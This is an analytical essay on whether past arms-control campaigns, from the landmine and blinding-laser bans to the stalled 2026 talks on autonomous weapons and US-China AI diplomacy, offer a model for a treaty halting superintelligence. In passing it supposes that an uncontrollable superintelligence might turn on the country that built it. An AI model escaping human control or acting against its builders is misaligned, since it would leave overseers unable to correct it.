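The obvious forum for a mine ban was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus. They met in Vienna in September 1995 to revise the treaty's weak rules on mines, failed to agree, and tried again in Geneva. In May 1996 they adopted stricter rules on the design and use of mines but did not ban them.

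Canada then invited governments that favoured a ban to a conference in Ottawa that October. Only those that endorsed the goal could take part fully, and the rest could watch. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited everyone to come back and sign a treaty by the end of 1997. He had not consulted Canada's main allies, and some were furious.

Canada led a core group of states seeking a ban on anti-personnel landmines, which included Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and South Africa. Austria wrote a first draft of the treaty, and members of the group hosted meetings to discuss it. The final negotiations opened in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States took part and asked for several changes, including an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. Under a consensus rule, the other states would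 have had to accept the American exceptions or end the talks without a treaty. They rejected the exceptions, and 122 states signed the treaty that December without the United States.

### What the landmine treaty has achieved

Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The number of countries that produce mines has fallen from more than fifty to about a dozen, and the legal trade has almost disappeared.

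The stigma may also have affected states outside the treaty. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992 and hardly used them for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But other non-members, including Russia and Myanmar, have used them heavily. Monitors recorded more than 6,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2024, roughly the level of the early 2000s and well above the low point in 2013. Myanmar and Syria, neither a member at the time, had the most casualties.

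In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. All five border Russia, which had never joined and had laid enormous minefields in Ukraine. The treaty lets a member leave six months after giving notice, so they had all left by the end of February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its membership, which the treaty does not allow.

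Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland are democracies that had obeyed the ban on anti-personnel mines, and they left the treaty because Russia, a hostile neighbour, had kept the weapon. Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, so fear of a hold-out does not make withdrawal inevitable. Members of a superintelligence treaty would face much more pressure to leave, because they would fear a rival gaining a decisive advantage, whereas mines only slow down an army.

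### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, at the same Vienna conference that failed to ban mines, CCW members agreed never to use or transfer laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. No army had used such weapons widely, but the United States and China were developing them, and a Chinese company had already offered one for sale at an arms fair.

The ICRC had laid the groundwork for a ban with expert meetings from 1989, where doctors and psychologists explained how sudden blindness affects people. American officials resisted a ban until Human Rights Watch publicised several US laser programmes in 1995, and the Pentagon changed its policy shortly before the Vienna meeting.

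The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent for opponents of superintelligence, because governments acted on a forecast of harm rather than waiting for a large number of victims. But armies gave up very little, because the ban covers only lasers specifically designed to blind. They could keep the lasers they valued for finding ranges and guiding bombs. The superintelligence campaign could similarly argue that governments and companies would keep today's AI, but few of the companies would consider giving up superintelligence a small sacrifice.

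### The nuclear ban treaty

Supporters of a nuclear ban copied the landmine campaign closely. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people, and the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted in 2016 to open negotiations on a treaty. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against it. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed out of the negotiations, and none has joined the treaty since.

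Campaigners had expected this, and hoped a ban would stigmatise the weapons and so put pressure on their owners at home. There are small signs of an effect. The large Dutch pension fund ABP, for example, announced in 2018 that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. But the nuclear-armed states have continued to modernise their arsenals, and China's roughly doubled between 2019 and 2025. Nearly all the treaty's members had already promised under an older treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so joining changed little for them.

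The stigma against landmines influenced the United States partly because American forces could manage without them. No nuclear-armed government believes it could manage without its deterrent, and most AI-producing governments probably don't believe they could manage without advanced AI either.

### Killer robots and the 2026 review conference

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 and calls for an international ban on weapons that select and kill targets without human control. Later that year, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss the subject. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter of support in 2015. In 2020 Belfield thought the campaign's prospects looked similar to those of the landmine campaign at the same stage. That comparison was generous, because the landmine campaign had taken five years to get a treaty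 and the robot campaign had already gone seven years without one.

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that the campaign to ban autonomous weapons relied too much on the landmine model. Autonomy is a function that software can add to many weapons, not an object that a soldier can pick up and destroy like a landmine. The campaign also had almost no victims to present. It argued that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers, but engineers might solve that problem. Rosert and Sauer recommend relying more on human dignity, the principle that no machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

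Superintelligence fits the landmine model badly for the first two reasons, but the third problem is reversed. As machines improve, the argument that they are incompetent gets weaker, while the argument that people will lose control of them gets stronger.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) held its review conference in Geneva that November. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The convention has 128 members, so the campaign would probably have won a vote.

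*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 got weaker each day. It first became a "framework protocol", which nobody could define. Later drafts proposed an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. The members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus over the next two years.

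Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and so has a reason to describe the result as a defeat. The conference president, Julien Thoni, was more hopeful. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that he told AFP the process should work out which of these weapons the law already forbids and which need regulation. But the main accounts agree on what happened to the word "negotiate", and the next stage has the same consensus rule. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for talking "for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

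Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons before the conference. Four of them had belonged to Canada's group on landmines, so they know how to leave a blocked forum. Norway led a similar exit in 2007, which produced a treaty against cluster munitions in under two years. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty could do the same, or negotiate through the General Assembly, but Russia and the United States, whose weapons worry them most, would probably not take part.

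### Do governments ban only the weapons they can do without?

A sceptic can explain the results of all four campaigns by how much governments needed each weapon, without mentioning victims, stigma or forums. Governments gave up blinding lasers because they hardly wanted them, and many gave up landmines because they had other ways to defend a border. Powerful governments kept nuclear weapons and are keeping autonomous weapons. If this is right, a superintelligence treaty has almost no chance, because no technology seems more useful to an army.

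Chemical weapons are harder for a sceptic of international bans to explain. Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, and in 1925 governments agreed not to use it in war. Germany had large stocks in the Second World War, including nerve agents that its enemies lacked, but did not use them on the battlefield, partly because it feared retaliation. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Price argues that stigma also mattered, because officers who regarded gas as illegitimate had not prepared their armies to fight with it.

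Iraq found gas useful against Iranian troops in the 1980s, yet in 1993 governments completed a treaty that bans chemical weapons altogether and provides for inspections of chemical plants. The United States and Russia declared nearly 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents between them and had destroyed all of it by 2023. Gas works poorly against soldiers with masks, and both countries also had nuclear weapons, so their example suggests only that a government may give up a useful weapon if it has a substitute.

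Biological weapons weaken the sceptic's case further. American trials in the 1960s suggested that germs released from aircraft could infect people over very large areas, yet President Nixon gave up the weapons in 1969. Some advisers argued that a country with nuclear weapons had little need of them, and that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help weaker countries, so the United States would be better off if nobody had them.

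The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet leaders clearly valued these weapons, and they signed because the treaty had no inspectors to catch them cheating.

| Weapon | Treaty | Could one state block the text? | Main states outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1972 | Yes | Israel |
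| Chemical weapons | 1993 | Yes | Egypt, Israel, North Korea |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | Yes | No major military power |
| Landmines | 1997 | No | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Nuclear weapons | 2017 | No | All nine nuclear-armed states |
| Autonomous weapons | None | Yes | – |

The major powers joined the treaties they could have blocked, but not the others. They let those texts through because they had already decided that a ban suited them, so the consensus rule was not the reason they joined. Moving negotiations to another forum can therefore free a willing majority from a veto, but it cannot bring in the country that used the veto.

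Military value explains which countries stay outside a ban better than it explains which weapons governments ban. Governments could give up chemical weapons because they had substitutes, but superintelligence has no obvious substitute, so a ban on it would need a different rationale. Nixon's reasoning for giving up biological weapons is more promising, because a government might give up a powerful technology if it feared others having it more than it wanted the technology for itself. A government could also come to fear its own superintelligence, which, unlike a germ bomb, might choose to turn on the country that built it. A superintelligence that nobody can control would have no military value to that country.

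### The race argument

The usual objection to a halt is that China would continue and win. President Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The strength of this argument depends on how dangerous the government thinks the race is. Suppose it scores a joint halt at 0, winning the race at +10, losing it at −10, and a disaster that ruins everyone at −100. If both countries build, each is equally likely to win. The table gives the average score for each choice, first with a 10 per cent chance that building leads to disaster, then with a 5 per cent chance.

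| Own choice | Rival halts, 10% risk | Rival builds, 10% risk | Rival halts, 5% risk | Rival builds, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | −19 | 0 | −14.5 |
| Build | −1 | −10 | +4.5 | −5 |

At 5 per cent, the government does better by building whether or not its rival does, so it would break any treaty it could. At 10 per cent, it does better by halting if its rival halts and building if its rival builds. A treaty could then hold as long as each side could check on the other.

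The scores are invented, and different ones would change the threshold. They also leave out third countries and the chance that a race makes a disaster more likely. But they show why a frightened government might still refuse to stop alone. The race argument is therefore strong against a unilateral halt and much weaker against a verified joint one. Campaigners need leaders in both countries to believe the danger is high, and public pressure on the US government does little to change what Chinese leaders believe.

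### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two presidents met three times in 2026, and AI was on the agenda each time. After the second meeting, a three-day summit in Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to disclose.

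Trump and Xi had both rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Miotti's (2023) plan for a halt, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, is a draft treaty that mainly bans AI systems above a computing limit but also includes an international hotline for incidents. Trump and Xi agreed to something like the hotline without the limit. This may still be useful, because officials who have handled a real incident together would know whom to call about a larger agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, weeks before they finished the test-ban treaty, but by then both governments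 wanted a ban of some kind.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would also use the dialogue to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could be a first step towards verification, since the two countries' inspectors cannot enforce a limit on dangerous abilities until they agree on how to measure them. But the presidents still disagreed in public, as Euronews reports in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two countries also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

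On 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That night in Geneva, diplomats were removing the word "negotiate" from the text on autonomous weapons, partly to satisfy the United States. A government can consistently take both positions if it wants to endorse a principle but keep the right to decide what it means. Campaigners for a superintelligence treaty should expect the same response, because governments could easily sign a joint statement that humans must stay in control without accepting any limits on what they do.

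Xi's support for safety cooperation is hard to interpret. China risks little by calling for cooperation that Trump rejects, and a limit on the most advanced systems would restrain American companies first. China may also worry about losing control of AI. A specific proposal, such as letting inspectors count the chips in Chinese data centres in return for the same access in America, would show how serious China is and would be harder for the US government to dismiss than a general appeal.

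### What middle powers could do

Other countries could draft a treaty without waiting for Washington and Beijing, as Canada's group did on landmines. Norway and Canada could not stop Russia from making mines, but the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make equipment, memory or processors that advanced AI chips depend on. If these four acted together, they could restrict the supply of new chips to any country that refused a halt.

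They would take a considerable risk. All four rely on the United States for security, and many of their machines contain American parts, which gives Washington legal control over some of their exports. They would also restrict some of their own most profitable companies. The chips already in data centres would keep working.

Chip restrictions might also become less effective over time. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. A Dutch or Japanese embargo would probably do the same. Asia Times also reports that in July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. Many developing countries supported the landmine ban because mines were injuring their own people, but a government that hopes for cheap AI from China has less reason to sign a treaty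 that would limit its supplier.

Middle powers with less control over chips could still refuse to host superintelligence development. If enough of them passed the same ban, a company that left the United States or China to avoid regulation would have fewer places to go. These countries could also train inspectors and test ways of checking data centres on their own territory, so that a working system was ready before the United States and China needed one.

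### A treaty without the leading developers

A superintelligence ban without the United States and China would do much less than the landmine ban did without them. Each country that cleared its minefields made its own land safer, whatever Russia did. But a country that gives up superintelligence would still be exposed, because a single hold-out could build one and cause the disaster the ban is meant to prevent. Members would give up some of the benefits of AI for little protection.

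Such a treaty might still help indirectly. Scientists and investors in the hold-out countries might become less willing to work on or fund something that a hundred governments had outlawed. Some already have doubts, as the resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI showed. Negotiators would also have an agreed text ready if an accident changed minds in Washington or Beijing. German politicians could act quickly after Fukushima partly because they already had a phase-out law.

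The drafters could protect early members by having the treaty take effect only once the main AI powers had joined. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has a similar rule, which requires 44 named countries to ratify it first. In late 2025 nine of those ratifications were missing, so the treaty still had no legal force after almost thirty years. The United States and China had never ratified it, and Russia had revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion between 1999 and 2025. Stigma partly explains this restraint, but much of it is due to the older nuclear powers already having tested weapons, whereas an AI company that stopped short of superintelligence would have no finished version to keep.
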